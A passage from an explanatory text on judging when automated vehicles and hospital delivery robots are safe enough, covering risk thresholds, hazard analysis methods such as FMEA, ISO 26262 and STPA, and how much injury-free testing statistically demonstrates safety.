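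The improvement is also uncertain. If the cars never got beyond 10% safer, a fleet covering 80% of the miles would save 2,960 lives a year instead of 26,640. Software can also get worse. Koopman and Widen note that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it, whereas human drivers do not all develop the same fault at once. Anyone using the future benefit to justify a present risk should therefore multiply that benefit by the probability of achieving it.

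Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the arithmetic above, a backlash that delays the mature fleet by a year leads to as many deaths as a year of waiting, and 144 times as many as the early fleet prevents in a year. The choice therefore depends partly on which delay is more likely.

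The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the business. Waymo kept operating in the same city and has since expanded. This single case suggests that a serious crash can end one company's business without stopping the industry.

### Why a lower total is not enough

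Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should cause less total harm than human drivers, but they argue that this is not enough. Their first reason is risk transfer, in which total harm falls but an identifiable group becomes worse off. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple pedestrian deaths. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so total road deaths would be about 22,600, compared with roughly 40,000 now. This would save more than 17,000 lives a year, but people who could not afford a robotaxi would be in much more danger whenever they walked.

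The German commission's reasoning supports the objection. Its members thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. They compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. This argument doesn't justify robotaxis that triple the danger to pedestrians, because pedestrians would have had good reason to refuse them from the beginning.

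Harm can also be concentrated in one kind of event, a pattern Koopman calls a risk hot spot. In his most extreme example, annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that almost nobody judges safety by total deaths alone. Real hot spots are milder, such as robotaxis repeatedly passing stopped school buses. They matter even before anyone gets hurt, because a recognisable pattern usually has a cause that engineers could fix.

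Another reason is negligence. Someone who has driven perfectly for 40 years still has to answer for running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver should not be able to offset negligent behaviour against a good average either. They also want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on crashes that are its fault and on crashes of every kind, because a fleet can avoid legal blame and still be involved in more crashes. For example, if a robotaxi fleet brakes unpredictably and gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers do, the drivers behind may be legally at fault every time.

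Finally, the improvement may come from other equipment. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Automatic emergency braking reduces this to 70, and adding a self-driving system raises it to 90. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, although its customers would be safer with the self-driving system switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's analysis, in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, though they still crashed much less often than the average American vehicle. The feature needed constant human supervision, so the figure does not carry over to driverless taxis, but it shows why an automated car should be compared with the same car without the automation as well as with the average car.

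Much of this case is a prediction about what the public will accept, and the imagined examples are weak evidence for it. The moral argument against risk transfer doesn't depend on this prediction, because it would apply even if the public never noticed who was being hurt.

### Several thresholds at once

Koopman proposes a set of separate thresholds, all of which a system must meet. He rejects the alternative of giving some deaths more weight, for example by counting a pedestrian's death as two, because a good enough result elsewhere could still offset a worse result for pedestrians. His approach follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough in every necessary respect rather than the best on a single scale. Koopman compares the thresholds to air and water, because a person needs both and extra air can't make up for a lack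 of water.

His list has eight thresholds, which he offers as examples:

| Threshold | What it requires | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | More injuries per mile than drivers on the same streets |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver | Turning in front of a speeding car |
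| No risk transfer | No substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group | More pedestrian deaths alongside a lower total |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Driving into flood water |
| Road rules | Obeying the law unless there is good reason not to | Rolling through stop signs |
| No negligence | Nothing that could cost a person their licence | Repeatedly running red lights |
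| Industry standards | Following safety and security standards | Skipping the hazard analysis |
| Transport system risk | No increase in harm across the whole transport system | Drawing passengers away from safer buses |

The 2024 paper has a similar list of six and adds that a company should not use its test drivers to take the blame for a badly designed system. After the Tempe crash, the test driver received probation, while Uber faced no criminal charge.

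Koopman sees no reason to hold a system back for further improvement once it has met every threshold, so he agrees with Kalra and Groves that perfection is the wrong standard. They disagree about a car that saves lives overall but fails one of the other thresholds. Koopman's approach would keep that car off the road, and some people would die in ordinary crashes that it would have prevented. He accepts that meeting all the thresholds may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first.

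The developer and the people at risk should agree in advance on which groups of road users to check and how large an increase in risk counts. If an analyst checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. A threshold for transport system risk is even harder to define, because a single developer has little control over that risk. A reader who commented on Koopman's post also objected that extra journeys have value. A robotaxi that takes a blind person to see friends adds miles and some risk, but few people would count that as a failure.

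Favarò and colleagues on Waymo's safety staff cite the 2024 paper and call it a "false choice" to set total outcomes against conduct in single events. They say the company has long used both. In its review, Waymo compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark and also assesses obedience to road rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. This is a fair description of good practice, but it does not refute Koopman and Widen, who put positive risk balance first on their own list.

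The two sides differ more over how to treat a system that misses one target. Koopman considers a system unacceptable if it misses even one threshold. Senior staff at Waymo weigh the 12 criteria together, and Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator is seldom enough to make the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked releases. This approach lets staff use judgement when a measure is new or unreliable, but they could also excuse a bad result with cyclists because the crash rate is good. The paper does not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot tell from it how large a shortfall the company would accept.

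### Writing the criterion down

The hospital could choose two thresholds, at most one injury a year and no added delay to emergency teams. Both sound clear, but two honest people could still disagree about whether the robots had met them. A usable version might read:

*With 40 robots making 800 trips a day on the adult wards, the expected number of people injured is no more than one a year. An injury is any physical harm that needs treatment, whoever was at fault. In addition, no emergency team has to slow down, stop or change its route because of a robot. A good result on one condition cannot make up for a bad result on the other.*

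The word "expected" matters because injuries vary by chance. A fleet that averages exactly one injury a year will cause two or more in about one year in four, so a single bad year would not prove that the hospital was wrong to approve it. For a fleet of this size, the limit equals one injury per 292,000 trips. Under the clause about fault, the hospital must count an injury to a visitor even if the visitor was looking at a phone. The second condition refers to individual events because an average could hide one cardiac arrest team stuck behind a robot for a minute.

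One injury a year is also a maximum, so the hospital should still fit the cheap bumpers. Before setting it, the hospital should find out how many people its porters injure now, and whether the robots would move that risk from staff to patients. The nurses, patients' representatives and emergency teams should have a say in both thresholds, since they or the people they care for will bear the risk.

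All of this needs to happen before the evidence arrives, because a manager who has already seen two injuries can easily find reasons to set the limit at two. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, with specialists recommending them and a separate safety board approving them. The hospital has already seen the results of its first trial, but it can still settle the wording before the next one, get approval from someone who is not responsible for the project's schedule, and require a written reason and a new evaluation for any later change.

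## Turning hazards into conditions for release

The hospital has set two limits: an average of no more than one injury a year, and no delay to any emergency team. Its engineers then use hazard analysis to work out how a robot could break either limit, what would prevent that, and which test would reveal the problem. This turns a general limit on harm into specific conditions for release.

### The procedure

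The methods differ in detail, but most teams follow roughly the same six steps:

1. Describe the system and its operating domain.
2. List the hazards.
3. Rate each hazard by how severe and how likely the harm is.
4. Write a safety requirement for each hazard that needs one.
5. Attach a test or an analysis to each requirement, with a pass condition.
6. Log whatever remains open and name the person responsible for it.

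Teams often describe the system too narrowly. Singapore Standards' *Safe deployment of robot systems in the healthcare sector* (2022) covers the interactions between people, robots and the building. If a hospital's engineers describe only the robot, they will probably miss hazards that involve a lift door, the wireless network or a nurse in a hurry.

A few hazards can lead to many requirements. When NHTSA studied a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, it set five safety goals for the vehicle and derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements from them. A requirement can also create a new hazard. A lock on the medicine drawer helps keep heart drugs from the wrong patient, but if the nurse's badge stops working, a patient who needs those drugs can't get them. The team therefore has to review the list of hazards after every design change.

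Some requirements are much easier to test than others. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, take examples from the UN rules for automated lane keeping. A minimum following distance gives a clear pass or fail in every test, so the manufacturer can present a table of all the tests and show how well they cover the operating domain. A ban on "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions also requires the manufacturer to argue which collisions those are. The rules give no measure for the requirement that the car should aim not to confuse other drivers, so the manufacturer can only show how the car behaves and let the authority check.

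Numbering the hazards in the log and linking each to numbered safety recommendations lets a reviewer quickly spot a hazard that has no recommendation. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) does this for a patient-assistance robot, where HN6, for example, is a patient falling because the robot unbalances them. The analysts also list their assumptions for experts in the field to confirm.

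### Finding broken parts

Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst asks what could cause the accident, then what could cause each of those causes, until only basic events remain, and joins the causes at each step with "and" or "or".

Suppose the accident is that a robot knocks over a patient in its path. This happens if the brakes fail, or if the laser scanner misses the patient and the touch-sensitive bumper also fails. For illustration, say that in any one encounter the scanner misses once in 1,000 times, the bumper fails once in 500 and the brakes fail once in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability of the accident is

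(1/1,000 × 1/500) + 1/1,000,000 = 3 in a million.

Now suppose the scanner and bumper share a cable that comes loose in one encounter in 20,000. That adds 50 in a million to the probability of the accident, making it almost 18 times as likely. The tree helps by prompting the engineers to ask whether two safeguards are really separate.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. The analyst takes each part in turn, asks how it could fail, and traces the effect on the whole system. Many teams score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA is good at finding a neglected sensor or connector, but it considers one cause at a time, so it can miss a combination of failures that a fault tree would reveal. Both methods look mainly for failures, so they can miss cases where a robot hurts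 someone while all its parts are working.

### The ISO 26262 rating

ISO 26262, the vehicle standard for harm caused by malfunctions, rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily people could still avoid the harm. At least 99% of drivers could avoid it at C1, and fewer than 90% could at C3.

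*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the three numbers can be added. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. An event with a lower total, or with a zero on any scale, gets no level.

Suppose a fault makes a car drift towards oncoming traffic. The harm could be fatal (S3), and the car is often on roads where it could happen (E4). If an attentive driver can easily steer back (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, the total is 10 and the level is D, although the steering hasn't changed.

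*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that a driverless system relies on parts designed for a car with a driver. Engineers have to analyse these parts again because the parts inherit stricter requirements. The driverless system also needs enough backup equipment that no single fault can stop it from reaching a safe state.

A scale that rates almost everything C3 does little to distinguish a good backup from a bad one. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with two criteria, which are how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup and reach a safe state in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

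The proposal also distinguishes the backup a company has designed from the one it can achieve in a particular place. A truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault may have to stop in its lane if the shoulder is blocked. Backups are graded in four classes. If the evidence falls one class short of the design, the company has to qualify its claim, test more or restrict the operating domain. If it falls two classes short, the claim is invalid in those conditions unless the company changes the design or the domain. This is a sensible improvement, but each developer would still have to use judgement to set the thresholds between classes.

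### Harm without a fault

For harm that occurs when nothing has broken, ISO (2022) has a separate standard, ISO 21448. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Here is how they might look in the hospital:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A visitor walks towards a robot in good light, and it stops | Nobody has considered party balloons, but the robots cope with them |
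| **Hazardous** | Sunlight on a polished floor blinds the camera | Nobody has considered that a child might ride on a robot |

The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas. For a known hazard, it can change the design or the operating domain, for example by fitting a second sensor or keeping the robots out of the sunny corridor. To find unknown hazards, it has to test the system in varied, realistic situations and look for surprises. If every week of testing still reveals a new kind of dangerous situation, many more probably remain.

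In *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos warn against saving time by testing only the situations that look dangerous, because a situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another with different sensors or software. They also call it a misconception that following both ISO standards fully covers a vehicle's safety.

### Unsafe interactions

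In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how an automatic protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which disposed of waste gas. This also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. Because the protection system worked as designed, looking for a broken part would not have revealed this danger.

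Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. The team first agrees which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out what could cause each dangerous case.

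If a hospital robot never receives the command to drive away, it may stay in front of a fire door. If the command comes too early, a nurse may still have a hand in the drawer. This could happen if the software sends the command when a scale shows that the drawer is empty, while the nurse expects the robot to wait for a button press. The nurse could then be hurt even though the scale, the software and the nurse all did what they normally do.

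In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of a prototype whose two robotic arms hold up patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from doing so. They combined STPA with SHARD, which asks what would happen if a service were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or a misunderstanding of what the system was doing, rather than from broken components. The design therefore blocks movement and X-rays until the system has verified the patient's posture, the equipment is ready and the radiographer has given approval.

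### What the methods find on the same system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 appeared on both lists. Of the 30 different hazards found, a team using only FMEA would have missed nine, and one using only STPA would have missed eight.

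*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees, but STPA took them longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use. But the experiment counted requirements, and a longer list does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

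Leveson reports that an expert team analysed a fertiliser plant before it opened, using HAZOP, a method that works through possible deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but overlooked the absence of a valve function, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem using STPA, with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

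This is impressive, but the researchers picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so the comparison cannot show how often HAZOP would catch a problem that STPA misses. Leveson also has an interest in the result because she invented STPA. However, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has written that research independent of STPA's developers shows it can be better than FMEA or fault trees at finding hazards with systemic causes.

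It is usually best to combine methods of hazard analysis. NRC records a presentation of industry-sponsored work on six methods, which concluded that no single one was sufficient. For the hospital, an FMEA of the robot's parts and an STPA of its work on the wards would be a reasonable start.

### The hospital's hazard table

Both of the hospital's main concerns have happened with delivery robots outdoors. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* describes a police report in which a robot knocked down a university employee, began to leave, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. 10News' *Ambulance on way to hospital collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026) reports that a patient had to change ambulances after the first one collided with a robot.

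ISO 26262 does not apply to hospital robots, but its scales are good enough for an illustration. Here, controllability means how easily patients and staff could avoid the harm.

| Hazard | Rating | Requirement | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot strikes a patient on crutches | S3 + E4 + C3 = 10 (D) | Stop before contact; wire the scanner and bumper separately | Crossings by a dummy on crutches, in all lighting and with each sensor disabled | Harmful contact in fewer than 1 in 40,000 encounters |
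| Robot blocks an emergency team in a corridor | S3 + E3 + C3 = 9 (C) | Clear the corridor when an emergency call goes out, even if the network fails | 50 unannounced drills across the wards | No team slows down, stops or changes route |
| Medicine reaches the wrong ward | S3 + E4 + C2 = 9 (C) | Unlock the drawer only for staff of the ward on the prescription | 500 deliveries with swapped loads, wrong destinations or wrong badges | The drawer never opens for the wrong ward |
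| Robot drives off while a nurse is unloading it | S2 + E4 + C2 = 8 (B) | Lock the wheels until the nurse closes the drawer and presses a button | 200 attempts to send it away early | The robot never moves |

The figure of 1 in 40,000 comes from the hospital's limit on injuries. Suppose nurses count encounters for a few weeks and estimate that robots will have to avoid a patient using crutches or a walking frame 20,000 times a year. The hospital allocates half of its yearly limit, or 0.5 injuries, to this hazard and keeps the other half for everything else, including undiscovered hazards. If it assumes that every harmful contact injures someone, the highest acceptable rate is 0.5/20,000, or 1 in 40,000 encounters. With the shared cable from the earlier example, the robot would fail this condition because it would knock someone over about once in 19,000 encounters.

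All four hazards could have occurred during the trial without reducing its 99.4% trip-completion score, because the manufacturer counts a trip as completed when the robot reaches the stop that staff entered and somebody unloads it. A robot can knock over a patient or hold up a cardiac arrest team for a minute and still complete its trip. If a nurse enters the wrong ward, the robot completes the trip by taking the medicine there. The robot that injures a nurse's hand has already reached its destination.

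### How the analysis fails

The most obvious weakness is that people can't analyse a hazard they haven't thought of. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, found that earlier studies of mobile robots often considered only encounters related to the robot's task. The published analysis of one walking aid, for example, recorded no hazards from nearby people or objects unrelated to its task. They recommend surveying the environment as well. In the hospital, somebody should walk the routes at different times of day and note everything a robot might meet, from a wet floor to a sleeping visitor's feet.

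A survey still can't guarantee a complete list, but a second analysis gives a rough idea of how much is missing. In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA found 13 of the 21 hazards on the FMEA list, or 62%. If the 22 hazards STPA found were also 62% of all hazards, the total would be about 36, and around six would be missing from both lists. The real number is probably higher, because obvious hazards are easy to find with either method, which makes the lists overlap more. The estimate also assumes that both analyses divide hazards up in the same way, which was not always true here.

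A complete list can also go out of date. At Moerdijk, tests had shown that the catalyst would not react with the chemical that operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and checking whether they still hold. For example, the hospital might have assumed that patients on crutches never use the service corridor, and a new physiotherapy room could make that false.

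Guessed probabilities are another problem. In the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues, which scored each factor from 1 to 5, an attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, giving a product of 15. This was the lowest of the 21 results, below a failed warning display at 18. They acknowledge that the product can mislead, and call for protection against the attack despite its low score. A simple safeguard is to require action on every failure with the highest severity score, whatever the product.

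It is better to measure a probability where possible. Op den Camp and colleagues describe data from more than 68,000 miles of European highway driving, in which other vehicles cut in front of the test car 6,316 times, or about once every 11 miles. Such figures don't always apply elsewhere. The most common gap at the start of a cut-in was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 in Germany, although the German data included only 161 cut-ins. Severity can be uncertain too. In its safety standard for personal care robots, ISO (2014) noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits in collisions. If the hospital is unsure how hard a robot can safely bump a frail patient, it should assume the worse value until it has evidence.

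People can also lower a rating to avoid expensive work. Suppose the manufacturer argues that a nurse can easily push a stopped robot out of an emergency team's way. That would change controllability from C3 to C1 and the safety level from C to A. The claim may be true, but before accepting it, the hospital should ask several nurses to push a fully loaded robot with its brakes locked. Assumptions about human reactions deserve particular suspicion. Boeing's rating of a flight-control hazard on the 737 MAX was based partly on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond.

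The temptation to lower a hazard's rating is greatest late in a project, when a serious hazard may require a redesign. In a presentation on STPA, Kim describes a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people then spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months. Leveson argues that pressure not to find major problems at this stage can reduce safety work to a formality. Starting early makes it easier to rate hazards honestly. It also helps to require evidence for every lowered rating, keep the old rating in the log, and have someone who isn't responsible for the launch date approve the change.

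Learned components make this harder. An FMEA can list "camera software fails to recognise a person" as a failure, but no one can list all the images that would cause it. Engineers should assume it will happen and design the rest of the robot accordingly. In the hospital, a laser scanner with a simple rule can stop the robot for any object within half a metre, whether or not the camera software recognises it. The scanner needs its own tests, because a thin crutch may be hard to detect. The manufacturer should also report the camera software's errors separately for crutches, wheelchairs, children and dim light, since a good average could hide a poor result for one of these. If the software does badly at night, the hospital can approve the robots for daytime only.

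The manufacturer has now run 600 crossings with a dummy on crutches, without a harmful contact. The condition stays open in the hospital's log because 600 crossings are far too few to show that the rate of harmful contact is below 1 in 40,000.

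## How much testing it takes to show safety

Nobody was hurt in the hospital's 5,000 trial trips or the manufacturer's 600 crossings with a dummy, but a fairly dangerous robot would often do as well in such short tests. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on its length, and the same arithmetic applies to robots, cars and aircraft.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every trip has the same probability *p* of injuring someone, regardless of what happened on earlier trips. The chance of *n* trips in a row without an injury is

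(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The larger *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Researchers usually rule out any value of *p* that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives the largest value that they cannot rule out:

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true rate were above the limit, the system would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the system is safe enough.

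For the hospital's 5,000 trips, the limit is about one injury per 1,670 trips. At 292,000 trips a year, the trial therefore can't rule out up to 175 injuries a year. To show that the robots injure at most one person a year, the hospital would need about 875,000 injury-free trips, or three years of work by the whole fleet. The 600 crossings rule out only rates of harmful contact above 1 in 200. To show a rate below 1 in 40,000, the manufacturer would need about 120,000 crossings without harmful contact, which would take five and a half months at one crossing every two minutes, day and night.

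An acceptable fleet could also fail the three-year test. If the robots injured one person every two years on average, they would be twice as safe as the hospital requires but would have only a 22% chance of getting through three years without an injury. A single injury raises the required testing time from three years to almost five.

### The same calculation for cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

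NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. That is almost the same as in 2016, but the rate changed in the years between. In 2024 it was 1.19, which would have required 252 million miles. NHTSA (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million. Because the rate changes, a developer could meet the target it set at the start of a long test and still have a system that is less safe than human drivers by the end.

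Deaths during the test push the requirement up quickly:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.5 billion |

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a modest amount is much harder. Let *H* be the human death rate and *A* the true improvement, so that *A* is 0.2 for a car that is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is equivalent to

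n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H)

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level. The 0.842 gives a car that is this much better an 80% chance of passing, since a test that good cars usually fail would be of little use. With the 2025 death rate, showing that a 20% safer car beats human drivers would take 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of *A*, so smaller improvements take many more miles to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

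Showing a large improvement takes far less driving, but the formula becomes unreliable because it assumes a fairly large number of deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for this reason. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 176 million miles, which is too low, because even a record with no deaths would have to be longer than that. An exact calculation gives about 570 million miles.

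Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to test whether a system causes fewer of them than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches the reported human injury rate, and 161 million miles enough to show a 20% improvement. A company can realistically drive that far, but probably not before its first launch.

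### Earlier results from aviation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions about systems that have to be far more reliable than cars. They considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single computer would run for more than a million years before it failed. With 10,000 running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

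They also asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend suggested it would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each bug was rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system handles inputs slowly. A flight computer handles ten or more a second, and somebody also has to check each answer.

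Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running at least as long again before its first failure. By the same formula, an observer who knew only about the hospital's 5,000 injury-free trips should give the robots a 1.7% chance of completing their first full year without an injury. That seems far too pessimistic, because the hospital knows much more about its robots, such as that they are slow and have bumpers. But it is hard to work out how much this knowledge should raise the estimate.

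### Using what is already known

Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, then uses the test results to update those probabilities. But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient curve to represent these probabilities may add unjustified assumptions. If the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

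Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The hospital might say only that it is 90% confident that the robots injure no more than one person in ten years. The method then considers every set of probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. If there have been no injuries, the worst case is that the robots either only just meet this goal or only just exceed the hospital's limit of one a year. After *n* injury-free trips, the confidence that they are within the limit is at least

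θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

θ is the confidence before testing. ε is the goal of one injury in ten years and *p* is the limit of one injury a year, both expressed per trip.

| Confidence before testing | Injury-free trips needed for 95% confidence | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 955,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| 80% | 506,000 | 1 year 9 months |
| 90% | 242,000 | 10 months |
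| 95% | None | None |

Strong prior evidence could save the hospital more than two years, but only if the 90% is justified. In the last row, the hospital doesn't need to test at all, so the argument depends entirely on a number somebody chose before the first trip.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems, which engineers can check by conventional methods. The hospital's laser scanner, with its simple stopping rule, is a good candidate.

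A manufacturer's good reputation is limited evidence that its next system will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe robots, we could therefore be about 86% confident in the sixth, and only if it were similar to the others.

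### Simulation, minor crashes and near misses

Simulation is the cheapest way to run more tests. A computer could simulate 120,000 crossings overnight, including many that would be too dangerous to try with people. But if the simulated crutch is easier for the scanner to detect than a real one, the simulation will overstate the system's safety no matter how many crossings it runs. The manufacturer should therefore repeat a sample of the crossings with real crutches and compare the results.

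A similar problem affects simulations of what would have happened if a car had acted differently. When a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a simulation can estimate this, but that the estimate depends on the model and may not be definitive.

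Another option is to count minor crashes and use them to predict severe ones. This works if the system has the same ratio of minor to severe crashes as human drivers, but that isn't guaranteed. Koopman and Widen doubt that minor crashes will predict deaths accurately. A car that has fewer minor collisions in car parks may be no better at noticing a pedestrian on a dark road.

Near misses are even more common. If the hospital expected 100 near misses for every injury, it could replace its limit of one injury a year with a limit of 100 near misses a year. It would then need about 8,750 trips without a near miss, which the fleet would complete in 11 days. But if the true ratio is 20 to one, 100 near misses a year would mean five injuries. The hospital would therefore have to measure the ratio, which requires some injuries, or justify it in another way.

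The hospital's records should also count false alarms and missed people separately. Stopping for a shadow and failing to stop for a person are both errors, but only the second is likely to hurt someone. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that records only that an error occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

### Updates and shared faults

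All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the RAND argument in a post quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He considers RAND's conclusion correct for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident, but the calculation also requires the environment and the pattern of driving to stay the same.

Developers of driverless cars change their software often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Suppose the hospital's robots have completed a million trips without an injury when the manufacturer sends an update. If the update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that injures someone every 10,000 trips, it adds an expected 0.29 injuries a year, almost a third of the hospital's limit. The million earlier trips provide no evidence about the new fault.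 If the fault is present, the whole fleet would have to run for 37 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it through an injury.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Resetting is the safe choice if nobody knows what an update has changed, but it discards too much evidence if the update only corrects a street name. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that carry over some confidence from an old version when there is good reason to think the new one is an improvement. Leaving the simple safety subsystem unchanged also helps, because its record then continues to count.

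Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because, it says, smaller groups would make differences harder to detect. The combined record includes the results of many updates, so it is good evidence about how well the company develops and checks them, but much weaker evidence about a version installed last week.

The calculations also assume that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet may have the same fault. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Koopman and Widen had warned in 2024 that a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, and that such events could invalidate forecasts that assume independence.

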